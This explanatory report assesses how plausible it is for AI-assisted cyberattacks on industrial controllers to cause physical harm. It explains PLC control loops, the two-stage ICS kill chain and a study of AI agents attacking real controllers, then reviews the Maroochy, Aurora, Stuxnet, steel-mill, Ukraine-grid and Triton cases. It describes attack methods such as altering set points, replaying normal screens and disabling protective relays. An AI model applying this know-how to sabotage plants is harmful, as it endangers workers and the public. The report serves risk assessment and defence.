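# AI-assisted cyberattacks on industrial controllers and heavy machinery: how plausible is physical harm?

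## What is an industrial controller, and how does a command become a physical effect?

Industrial controllers are the computers that run pumps, furnaces, turbines, cranes and other heavy machines. For a command to have a physical effect, the controller must accept it, and it must reach an output that drives a motor or a valve. The motor must then run for long enough to have a significant effect, without anything else in the plant stopping or undoing the change. A cyberattack meant to cause physical harm has to get through the same steps. Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write much of an attacker's code, but the question is how many of these steps code alone can cover.

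### The controller and its cycle

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process. It consists of controllers, operator screens, networks and software.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts human safety first in OT and the process second, whereas an office IT department mostly protects data. Restarting an office server is routine, but restarting the controller of a continuous process may spoil production, so plants plan outages days or weeks ahead and security updates wait for them. OT equipment also often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five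 for office components. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or even password protection. That mattered less when plants kept their control networks isolated, but ordinary network hardware now links many of them to the office and beyond. An attacker who reaches a controller may therefore find it poorly defended, but knowing what to do with it takes engineering knowledge more than IT knowledge.

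The most important controller for this report is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a stored program and sets motors, valves or breakers. The first one, built in 1969 for General Motors, replaced panels of relays that electricians had to rewire for every change in the production line. With a PLC, an engineer loads a new program instead. This ease of reprogramming also makes PLCs attractive to attackers.

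A PLC program repeats a scan cycle for as long as the controller has power. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on control programs, divides the cycle into three steps. The input scan copies the sensor readings into a table in memory, the logic execution runs the program on those readings, and the output scan sends the results to the equipment. The cycle runs under strict time limits.

In a water system, for example, a pump fills a tank that customers draw from. A sensor measures the water level, and a PLC sets the pump's speed. A float switch wired directly into the pump's power circuit acts as a high-level cut-out, stopping the pump when the water nears the brim, whatever the PLC commands.

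In each cycle the PLC reads the level *h*, compares it with the desired level *r* (the set point) and computes a pump speed. In the simplest version the speed is proportional to the gap:

speed = *K* × (*r* − *h*)

where *K* is a constant that an engineer chose for this tank. If customers draw more water, *h* falls, the gap grows and the pump speeds up. This is feedback control, or a closed loop: the result of the last action becomes an input to the next one. (Real controllers usually add terms for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing.) Stouffer and colleagues distinguish the closed loop from an open loop, which follows fixed settings without checking the result, and from manual mode, in which a person does all the controlling.

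### Screens, workstations and layers

People reach the PLC in two ways. Operators use a screen, called a human-machine interface, to watch the level and change the set point. Engineers use a computer, called an engineering workstation, to program and configure controllers. The PLC doesn't depend on either from minute to minute, so it keeps running the pump if the operator's screen goes dark.

An intruder can change a value, as an operator would, or change the program, as an engineer would. Changing the program gives more control. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing PLC programs, points out that even a small change in the logic may directly alter the physical process.

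Plants arrange this equipment in layers, usually described using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, still treats the model as widely accepted.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
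| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past levels |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Email, billing |

Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to let each level communicate only with the levels next to it, and to place a buffer network between the office and the plant. An attacker who starts from a clerk's email account would then have to cross several boundaries to reach the pump. The float switch does not appear on the map because it has no network connection.

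Real plants do not always follow this layered layout. Some have an exposed controller, meaning one that anyone can reach directly from the public internet, so the layers above it do not protect it.

### Why an accepted command may change nothing

An intruder who can write values into the PLC's memory does not necessarily control the pump, even if the PLC acknowledges each write. In *PLCBench*, a study of AI attacks on real controllers, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid write may have no bearing on the process, the control program may overwrite it, or it may be too weak to sustain a physical condition.

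Suppose the intruder changes a number that the program uses only for a monthly report. The PLC stores the new value, and reading it back confirms that it was saved. This does not affect the water level, because nothing in the control loop depends on that number.

Now say the intruder finds the right place and sets the pump output to full speed. This command does touch the process, but in the next cycle the program computes the speed afresh from *r* and *h* and writes its own answer over the intruder's. How much happens in between is simple arithmetic. The level changes at the rate

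d*h*/d*t* = (inflow − outflow) / *A*

where *A* is the floor area of the tank. With an area of 10 square metres and a pump that delivers 50 litres a second (invented figures), a tenth of a second at full speed adds 5 litres, or half a millimetre of water. Ten minutes at full speed, with nobody drawing water, would add three metres. Heavy equipment and large volumes respond slowly, so in a process like this one a command has to last. Some equipment is much quicker: a breaker that opens for a moment has already cut the current.

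A lasting effect comes from changing something the program relies on. If the intruder alters the set point, the PLC reads the false *r* in every cycle and drives the water to the wrong level. The same feedback that erased the previous command then holds the water there, correcting for every change in demand.

Even so, the tank may not overflow. If the false set point is below the float switch, the tank will be slightly too full, which may not matter. If it is above the switch, the water reaches the switch and the pump stops. An operator may also notice the rising level and switch to manual control. To make the tank overflow, the intruder would also need the float switch cut-out to fail, which no message to the PLC can cause. In larger and more dangerous plants, a safety instrumented system plays a similar role. This is a separate controller whose only job is to bring the process to a safe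 state when limits are passed, though some of these systems have network connections.

An attacker who sees only the PLC's replies cannot tell these cases apart. Reading a value back confirms that the controller stored it, but the attacker must observe the process itself to know what happened to the water. Zhou and colleagues therefore score the stored value and the physical effect separately, and they also distinguish temporary deviations from lasting ones.

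### Disruption, damage and injury

A physical effect could be anything from a stopped pump to a dead worker, so it helps to distinguish three levels. Disruption means that a process stops or misbehaves, damage means that equipment breaks, and injury means that people are hurt or killed.

In the tank example, it is a disruption if the float switch trips the pump or the operator loses the reading on the screen. It is damage if the cut-out fails and the overflow ruins the motor. If the tank holds hot or corrosive liquid instead of water, the same overflow can injure someone standing below. The same code can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on what the tank holds, whether the cut-out works and where workers are standing.

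The NIST handbook's list of possible incidents makes much the same distinctions. Blocked information can disrupt operation, interference with equipment protection puts costly and hard-to-replace machines at risk, and interference with safety systems puts lives at risk. Harm doesn't always progress through these levels in order, because a long failure of a water or power supply may harm people far away without breaking any machines. Stouffer and colleagues also describe how a failure in one infrastructure can spread to others.

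### Two stages of an attack

If a lasting effect depends on the particular tank, an attacker needs more than access to the system. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), published through the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, presents a model centred on this idea. The model extends the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin created in 2011 to describe the steps of an intrusion into an office network. Assante and Lee added a second stage because they judged the original chain too short for industrial attacks.

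Stage 1 is the intrusion. The attacker researches the target, prepares a tool or picks a route, gets in (for example, with a deceptive email or a stolen remote-access password) and sets up a dependable way to send commands. The attacker then looks around and copies information. Much of what they want to know about the industrial process is on ordinary office networks or with a supplier. This stage resembles espionage against any company.

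In Stage 2, the attacker develops an attack on the process at this one installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment, then delivers and triggers it. For the tank, that would mean working out which stored value is the set point, how fast the level rises, where the float switch sits and what the operator would see. Understanding how a particular plant behaves and which changes would harm it is called process knowledge. Development and testing can leave a considerable gap between the stages. Most of this work happens away from the plant, where the defenders are unlikely to notice it.

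Assante and Lee illustrate the difference with two malicious programs. Havex collected data from thousands of sites over at least three years, but as of 2015 they knew of no documented follow-up, so they class it as Stage 1 only. Stuxnet, which reportedly destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, went through both stages.

How much an attacker gains by going through Stage 2 depends on the aim. Assante and Lee sort the possible effects into loss, denial and manipulation, and apply these to the operator's view, to control and to safety. A blank screen at the tank would be a loss of view. A false reading that looks normal while the water rises would be a manipulation of view, which is much harder to arrange. They consider denial of service, which only stops the system from working, significantly easier than manipulating a process in a designed way.

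Two case studies are weak evidence for a general law, and Assante and Lee point out exceptions to their model. An attacker can skip Stage 1 if controllers are exposed, and a clumsy search of a plant network during Stage 1 can knock out communication hardware and cause an unplanned disruption. So attackers probably need Stage 2 to produce a predictable effect, especially predictable damage. Crude interference can stop a process without Stage 2 and could, with bad luck, do worse.

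### What "AI-assisted" covers

"AI-assisted attack" can describe very different amounts of AI involvement. In the simplest case, a person asks a chatbot for a script, then reads, corrects and runs it. The model saves them some typing and perhaps some study. With more assistance, the person may paste in error messages or pages from a stolen manual and ask what to try next, while still carrying out every action by hand.

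An AI agent is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its next step with little human direction. In the usual loop, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the model selects one action, a surrounding program checks it and carries it out, and the model receives the outcome before selecting again. Unlike a chatbot, an agent changes the target as it works and can use the target's response to correct a wrong guess.

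Neither arrangement shows by itself that AI made an attack possible. The useful measure is uplift, the extra capability AI gives an attacker beyond what they would have with other available tools. A chatbot that writes an entire script provides almost no uplift if a free public program could have done the same job.

AI that plant owners install in their own systems is a separate subject, which CISA's guidance covers. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which opened the revision of the OT handbook in January, lists AI among the technologies on which NIST proposes new or expanded advice.

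AI may help attackers more in Stage 1 than in Stage 2. Stage 1 is largely ordinary computer intrusion, where general coding skill is useful against almost any target. Stage 2 depends on facts about one plant, which a model cannot have learned from public text if nobody published them. An agent might still discover some of them by changing a value and watching the process. In 2015 Assante and Lee expected only brazen attackers to develop an attack on a running plant, because the owner might notice. Zhou and colleagues built their test around such an attacker. The agent receives the address of a controller, a description of the process and limited feedback from it, and must find out which stored values move the machinery.

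## Which cyberattacks have physically damaged equipment?

The attackers in the best-documented cases of physical harm knew far more about their targets than the AI agent in Zhou and colleagues' test did. One had supervised the installation of the system he attacked, and another group probably tested its code on a working copy of part of its target. Attackers also appear to have damaged two steelworks, but much less is public about how. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid did not cause this kind of damage, and neither did the Triton malware, which intruders planted in a safety system. The evidence of damage ranges in quality from a criminal trial to a video that the attackers released.

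### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a rural district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, Australia, had a sewer network with 142 pumping stations. Each station had a small computer that started and stopped the pumps, reported alarms and exchanged messages with a control centre by radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had just installed this system, and an engineer named Vitek Boden had been its site supervisor for about two years. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, reconstruct what happened next from court records and other public documents. Boden resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but the council turned him down in January.

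Then pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations dropped out of contact. The council suspected the new installation, so Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. The system kept no log of its radio traffic, so the engineers could not see where a command had come from. They added a recording program in early February, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), and by 16 March they had established that a person was causing the faults.

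The contractor's investigator blocked the false messages for a while, but the intruder then impersonated a different station and briefly shut the investigator's computer out of the network. The central computer no longer had proper control. The council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but they could not keep up, and on 26 March a station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and then flowed into a tidal canal. An environmental official said that marine life died and the creek turned black. Idaho National Laboratory puts the council's costs at A$176,000, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000.

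The attack doesn't seem to have damaged the pumps. Disrupting them was enough to cause the spill, because sewage keeps arriving when the pumps stop. In the water tank described earlier, by contrast, stopping the pump is the safe outcome.

Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, shortly after another round of interference. They found a pumping-station computer belonging to Hunter Watertech, a two-way radio and a laptop with the contractor's own configuration software. The software had no practical use except to communicate with this kind of system. Boden had little need to write code because he had the right equipment and knew the network. Witnesses at his trial said that the intruder probably knew the system better than the council's technical staff did.

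This is the only case here that a criminal court has tested. Boden argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have produced some of the messages. The contractor's engineers answered that those messages came from maintenance staff trying to undo the interference. The case summary at Queensland Judgments lists guilty verdicts on 30 counts, including one of causing serious environmental harm, and a two-year prison sentence. Abrams and Weiss report that his appeal failed, but the court set aside six of the convictions in 2002 and left the sentence in place.

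Abrams and Weiss credit the arrest to a chance traffic stop in one passage and to police surveillance in another. The surveillance version is probably right, because it appears in their account of the trial evidence. They also write that the problems associated with the attack stopped with the arrest, whereas Idaho National Laboratory found that the number of faults did not return to normal until October. Both may be true, because errors introduced by the intrusions could have remained after the intrusions ended.

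### The Aurora generator test, 2007

The Maroochy attack left open whether commands alone could wreck a large machine. In March 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory tested this on a diesel generator. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* describes a 27-ton, 2.25-megawatt machine and reports that the aim was to find out whether someone could destroy large infrastructure by manipulating its control components.

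A generator that feeds a power grid has to turn in step with it. Normally a circuit breaker connects the two only when they are aligned. According to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, the breaker in the test repeatedly opened and then closed when the generator was out of step with the grid. Each time it closed, the grid forced the generator's heavy rotor back into line, and the repeated mechanical stress damaged the generator.

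A breaker acts almost at once, unlike the pump in the tank example, and here the grid supplies the destructive force. The attacker only has to connect the machine to the grid at the wrong moment.

There is good evidence that the generator broke. CNN broadcast footage of the smoking machine in 2007. In 2014 the department also released 840 pages of documents, apparently by accident. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, the requester wanted files about an unrelated series of foreign cyberattacks with the same code name. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* reports that the documents include a cost of about $2.8 million and a warning that the flaw affected utilities, refineries, pipelines and water systems.

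The test's implications for real attacks are more debatable. A critic quoted in Computerworld said that either Aurora was an expensive demonstration with hyped results, or the industry had left a serious weakness open for seven years. Control Global, a trade publication for automation engineers, defended the test, saying that industry experts had planned it, installed the generator as it would have been in real use and validated the results. That is a fair answer to doubts that such damage is possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how hard the attack would be for an outsider, because the testers did not have to break into someone else's plant or discover how it worked.

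People also disagree about how much the code mattered. A *Wired* article described the Aurora test as 30 lines of code blowing up a generator. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) objected that Aurora was not a malware demonstration and that the damage required no lines of code. EPRI's account supports this, since a switching mistake by the operators could do equivalent damage. Either way, the programming was trivial compared with the electrical engineering. An AI system that writes code would therefore have saved the testers very little work, although one that could explain generator protection to a novice might be more useful. The same knowledge also helps defenders, since EPRI's proposed remedy was improved protection.

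### Stuxnet: two ways to break a centrifuge

Stuxnet is malware built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran. It became public in 2010, but the campaign had begun years earlier. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analyzed the code along with photographs and video of the plant to work out what the attackers had tried to do.

Enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, tall rotors that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Iran's plant at Natanz linked them in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges were IR-1s, an obsolete model that Iran never managed to run reliably but could build faster than they broke. To keep the plant running despite the breakages, Iran built an unusual protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it from the others. Isolating several in the same part of a cascade made the gas pressure rise, so Iran added exhaust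 valves to release the excess.

Langner found two separate attacks in Stuxnet. One raised the gas pressure and the other changed the rotor speed.

The pressure attack was the older and much more complex of the two. Someone uploaded a sample to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The attack took over the controllers of the protection system. It closed valves so that gas could enter part of a cascade but not leave, and it falsified pressure readings so that the exhaust valves stayed shut. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed a recording of normal operation. In Assante and Lee's terms, the attack combined manipulation of view, of control and of equipment protection.

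The attackers seem to have held back on purpose. Langner notes that the code monitored the centrifuges closely, apparently so that it could stop before a catastrophe. If the gas had solidified, hundreds of centrifuges could have failed together, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He concludes that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after an attack. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion. The pressure attack, apparently active by late 2007, hit only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, so it could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

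The pressure attack's precision also made it fragile. Iran later changed the number and arrangement of centrifuges in a cascade, and according to Langner's analysis, any such change would have made the attack useless. Outsiders don't know whether the attack ever worked.

In 2009 the attackers switched to the speed attack, which targeted the controllers that drive the rotors. About once a month it made the rotors spin too fast, or slowed them almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. A rotor vibrates at certain speeds and can break each time it passes through one of them. The attack suspended the legitimate control program while it ran, so any screen that displayed the rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value. The speed attack was far less subtle than the pressure attack. Langner remarks that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken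 off their ear protection. The speed attack also did not try to disable the protection system, which continued to isolate broken centrifuges.

### Stuxnet: access, knowledge and testing

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry Stuxnet inside. The early version needed someone to install it directly or open an infected project file on an engineering workstation. The 2009 version could also copy itself through trusted networks and USB sticks. It used Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft (zero-days) and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software.

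Langner thinks Stuxnet reached the plant through contractors. Their laptops were easier to infect than the plant was, and they would eventually connect them to its most critical systems. They also had other clients, which is how he explains Stuxnet's spread to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Once the code was on a controller, the attackers had no technical means of stopping the attack.

Stuxnet attacked the controllers through legitimate product features, such as the ability to load a new program, and exploited no programming errors in them. A tool that finds software bugs would therefore have helped the attackers get through Windows, but it would not have helped them break the centrifuges. For that, they needed to know which features to use and what each one would do to the gas or the rotors.

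If Natanz was Stuxnet's target, the attackers knew something about the plant's equipment that international inspectors did not. Stuxnet searched for two particular makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed, and one of them came from a little-known Iranian firm. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency did not know which converters Natanz used, even though its inspectors visited the plant regularly.

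Much of this knowledge would not have been stored on a computer, where hackers could steal it. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) stresses that engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down, including the detailed methods and settings for controlling centrifuge pressure. She thinks the attackers needed human spies to get this knowledge, and spies are expensive and run serious risks.

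Langner concludes that the attackers must also have had a fully working IR-1 cascade, running on real uranium hexafluoride, to test the code. He considers the code too complex to have worked without thorough testing, and a test on empty centrifuges would have been misleading because a rotor behaves differently when it contains gas. His conclusion is an inference from the code, though a reasonable one, and it is the main reason he thinks Stuxnet itself was beyond criminals and terrorists.

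How long all this took is not public, but development must have started before 2007, because the pressure attack existed by then, and the campaign went on until 2010. Slayton names the United States and Israel as the attackers, and Langner notes that US officials were eager to describe the operation to David Sanger of the *New York Times*. Neither government's account of the damage is available, so outsiders have to estimate it from inspection reports.

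### Stuxnet: how many centrifuges, and how much delay?

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues' analysis of the IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran's Natanz plant. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed, its highest number until then. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, and those 11 held 1,804 centrifuges. The researchers concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken.

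However, centrifuges at Natanz often broke in normal operation. Officials told Albright and colleagues that as many as ten percent might fail in a normal year, or about 870 at a plant of that size. The 1,000 failures are slightly more than that. But if they all happened within about three months, as the inspection reports suggest, the failure rate was four to five times as high.

Albright and colleagues also considered whether a bad batch of components was the cause. That would explain why one section had so much more damage than another, but not why the centrifuges ran for so long before failing. Two further pieces of evidence favour Stuxnet. The normal motor frequency in its code matched the IR-1's, and President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". However, nobody could confirm that Natanz had the frequency converters that Stuxnet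 looked for.

In 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the apparent damage. By October 2011, it stated outright that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner was more cautious in 2013, because no one had published how many controllers Stuxnet infected and the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet probably broke many centrifuges, but the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many broke from any cause.

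How far this delayed Iran is a separate dispute. Langner estimated two years. Slayton puts it at fewer than three months.

The production figures favour the lower estimate. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and stayed at the higher level for months. In an update quoted by Iran Times, the institute where Albright and colleagues worked said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. According to Langner, Iran also had plenty of spares, with about 4,000 centrifuges operating in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock.

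But output might have been higher still without Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues noted that production remained far below the machines' theoretical capacity, and that from February to August 2010 Iran had to feed in more uranium for each unit of product. In the update, they also estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total, in which case losing 1,000 used up about seven or eight percent of them.

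Langner accepts that Stuxnet did not reduce production significantly, so his two-year estimate of the delay can't be measuring lost uranium. He puts more weight on the machines' shortened lives and on the engineers' confusion about why their plant kept failing, and it is hard to say how many months of delay that confusion caused. Slayton's figure looks closer on the narrower question of how much enriched uranium Iran failed to make.

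### Was Stuxnet worth the cost?

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton compared Stuxnet's costs as well as its effects, and concluded that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. The largest expense was intelligence. Both sides spent most of their money on skilled people, such as hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers, and relatively little on technology. Slayton also concluded more generally that attackers lose much of their advantage when they move from information networks to physical infrastructure.

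Lindsay, a political scientist, had reached a similar view in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He reads Stuxnet as evidence against the idea that the internet gives weak countries a cheap way to hurt strong ones. In his account, it took a strong state to turn malware into a working weapon, and even then the weapon only slightly increased that state's power.

It is difficult to generalise from Stuxnet partly because its makers chose an unusually hard task, which was to damage a secret plant repeatedly, for years, without anyone noticing. An attacker who doesn't mind being caught could skip much of that work. Langner points out that power stations and chemical plants use standard designs and products from a handful of suppliers, so what an attacker learns about one may apply to many others. He expected imitators to choose such plants and to accept a cruder, less reliable attack.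 Slayton and Lindsay are convincing about the cost of precise, covert sabotage, but their argument applies less to crude attacks on common equipment.

Slayton also warns that the expense should not be very reassuring. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far more than they spent on attacking or defending it, and another determined adversary might also be willing to pay. If AI lowers the cost, it will presumably lower the cost of skilled programming first, since the espionage and the test cascade are harder to replace.

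### The German steel mill, 2014

The evidence for the attack on a German steel plant is one short account in the annual report for 2014 from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and later retellings depend on it. The BSI did not name the company or say when the attack happened, as *Cyber-attack causes ‘massive’ damage to German steel plant* noted at the time.

According to the BSI, the attackers used a deceptive email to get into the office network, then moved into the plant network. This is the usual Stage 1 route in Assante and Lee's model. Parts of the control system then began to fail. De Tomas Colatin writes in *Steel mill in Germany (2014)* that these failures accumulated until staff could not shut down a blast furnace. Silicon UK quotes the BSI as saying that the furnace was left in an "undefined condition", which caused massive damage to the whole system.

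A blast furnace contains molten metal, so losing control of one could easily kill people. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* noted that no injuries were reported. The German government never disclosed the extent of the damage, so it is impossible to say what "massive" meant.

The attackers' intentions are just as unclear. The BSI credited them with knowledge of industrial control systems, which might suggest deliberate sabotage. But a skilled intruder exploring the network could also have knocked out components without understanding how that would affect the furnace. Assante and Lee had warned of accidents like this during the intrusion stage. Deliberate damage would probably have required considerable knowledge of the industrial process, whereas an accident would show that someone can wreck a furnace without knowing much about furnaces, though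 not reliably or on demand.

The attack probably happened much as the BSI described, because the BSI is a competent government agency with no obvious reason to invent it. But the account has too little detail to support any estimate of how much skill or preparation the damage required.

### Khuzestan Steel, 2022

On 27 June 2022, Khuzestan Steel, one of Iran's largest steelmakers, stopped production. The company blamed "technical problems" following "cyberattacks", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Steel Firm Halts Production After Cyberattack* (2022). A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and said it had also attacked two other state-owned steel companies.

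The claim of physical damage rests largely on what appears to be security-camera footage released by the group. BBC's *Predatory Sparrow* describes workers leaving part of the plant, a machine starting to spew molten steel and fire, and people then hosing down the flames. *Cyberattack forces Iran steel company to halt production* (Debre, 2022), an Associated Press report, identifies the machine as heavy equipment on a line that makes steel billets, the bars that mills later roll into other products.

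Some other evidence supports the video. According to SecureWorld (2022), the Associated Press reported that the equipment belonged to Khuzestan Steel. The BBC describes another online video, in which factory staff shout for firefighters and talk about damage to equipment. The company confirmed that there had been a cyberattack and that production halted, but its statement doesn't establish whether the attack caused the fire or how badly the fire damaged the machine.

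The other two companies reported no disruption to their operations. If the group did reach all three, as it claimed, the same attackers would have caused a fire at one plant and had little or no effect at the others on the same day. They may have wanted only one fire, or their access to the other companies may not have been enough to cause one.

IranWire reported that Predatory Sparrow claimed to have taken extreme care to avoid harming innocent people. The footage is consistent with this, since the workers walk away before the steel spills. If the group waited for them to leave, it must have been able to watch the factory floor and must have known roughly what the machine would do. But the attackers also chose which footage to publish, and the workers may have left for some other reason. Even with careful timing, the molten steel could still have hurt someone.

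Nobody has firmly established who the group is. In its messages, it presents itself as a hacktivist group targeting companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CCDCOE's *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, an entry in a legal database from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the states that analysts have considered as possible sponsors. A state sponsor could have supplied the kind of intelligence that Stuxnet needed, but if a small group acted alone, the attack probably took far fewer resources. We therefore can't tell from this case how many resources it takes to cause a fire in a steelworks.

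The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Access | Knowledge of the plant | Preparation | Damage or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy | Radio, using the contractor's equipment and software | Two years as site supervisor | Weeks after the job refusal, building on those two years | About 800,000 litres of sewage |
| Aurora (test) | Arranged in advance | Experts planned the test and set up the machine | Duration unknown; cost about $2.8 million | One 27-ton generator |
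| Stuxnet | Probably contractors' laptops and USB sticks | Detailed, including facts that inspectors lacked | Probably years, with a working test cascade | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges |
| German steel mill | Deceptive email, then office and plant networks | Some knowledge of control systems | Unknown | "Massive", but never specified |
| Khuzestan Steel | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Fire at one machine, extent unconfirmed |

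## Why did attacks on power grids and safety systems stop short of greater damage?

In the best-known attacks on electricity and heating systems, skilled intruders reached equipment that could have caused much more harm than it did. They blacked out parts of Ukraine twice, shut down a refinery, cut the heating in several hundred apartment buildings and disabled control devices at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Yet the outages lasted two days at most, and there are no reports of a wrecked turbine or an injured worker. The reasons vary. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand, faulty code spoiled the two most ambitious attacks, and in Poland the attackers mostly destroyed devices that weren't needed to keep the power on. The attackers' aims are less certain, because investigators have had to infer most of them from the tools used.

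### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to a US government account reported by NDTV. They opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect lines and substations to the rest of the grid. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, says the attacks affected up to 225,000 customers and were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages. The first public figure was 80,000 because it came from only one of the three companies. A customer can be a whole household or business, so the number of people without power was probably higher.

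The companies restored all services within three to six hours without their control software, which was still infected. According to SANS, field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. An open breaker stops the current but leaves the lines and transformers intact, so power returns once somebody closes it.

SANS adds that utilities more dependent on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. The short outage therefore depended on having crews who could still run the grid by hand. The control systems took much longer to recover than the power supply did. NDTV reported that the affected sites were still operating under constraints more than two months after the attack.

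The attackers clearly wanted an outage and probably wanted a longer one, since Dragos, an industrial security company, says they took steps to delay the recovery. There is much less reason to think they wanted to break machinery. These companies distributed power to customers, and the public accounts describe no attempt to repeat the Aurora test by reconnecting a generator out of step. Ukrainian crews kept the outage short, but the lack of broken equipment probably has more to do with the attackers' choices.

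### Ukraine, 2016

In 2016, attackers cut power in the Kyiv region using malware built for electricity grids, known as Industroyer or Crashoverride. Power returned after just over an hour, so the attack at first looked like a weaker repeat of the one in 2015.

Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the attackers meant the blackout to be only the first step. In his reconstruction, summarised in SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, one part of the malware opened breakers through remote terminal units, the small computers that link a substation to its control centre. Another part deleted configuration files to make recovery harder. A third targeted protective relays, devices that detect dangerous currents and trigger a breaker to cut them off.

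Slowik's argument depends on the order of these steps. Disabling a relay has no visible effect while the power is off, but when staff restore the supply, a surge could flow through transmission equipment with nothing to interrupt it. If Slowik is right, the attackers had found a way to exploit the quick restoration that had saved the grid in 2015. Had the attack worked, the outage might have lasted months, because damaged transmission equipment needs repair or replacement.

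The relay tool failed to disable the relays because it contained coding errors. The attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended. Slowik says that even if the tool had worked, the result would have been unclear, because electricity transmission has many other controls and safeguards.

The attackers may instead have been testing malware that they meant to use fully somewhere else. In an earlier analysis, Dragos noted that the malware did not appear to have used all its functions, and suggested that the Kyiv substation attack may have been more of a proof of concept than a full demonstration.

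The two readings overlap, since a trial could include a real attempt to cause damage. Slowik explains the relay tool better, because it is hard to see why else someone would disable protection just after causing a blackout. But only the tool, its errors and the short outage are established. The plan to destroy equipment is inferred from the sequence of steps, and nobody can say how close it came to succeeding.

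The attackers also had an unusual mix of skills, since they understood the electrical side well but made errors in their code. According to Dragos's earlier analysis, the malware was built with good knowledge of grid operations, which let it work without depending on any one manufacturer's products. An AI coding assistant might have found some of the coding errors, although an error in how code communicates with a relay may only show up on a real relay.

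### Triton, 2017

Triton is malware that targets safety instrumented systems. Attackers used it in 2017 at a refinery, which earlier reports had identified as a petrochemical facility in Saudi Arabia. Disabling a safety system removes a protection that people near the plant depend on.

The attackers' mistake and the design of the safety system both limited the harm from the Triton malware. PortSwigger quotes the US Department of Justice as saying that Triton caused a fault when the attackers deployed it, and that the safety systems responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. The safety system was designed to stop the plant when the system itself malfunctioned. The shutdowns disrupted production, but they left the plant in a safe state and led investigators to the malware. If the system had kept the plant running despite the fault, the same mistake might have left it without protection.

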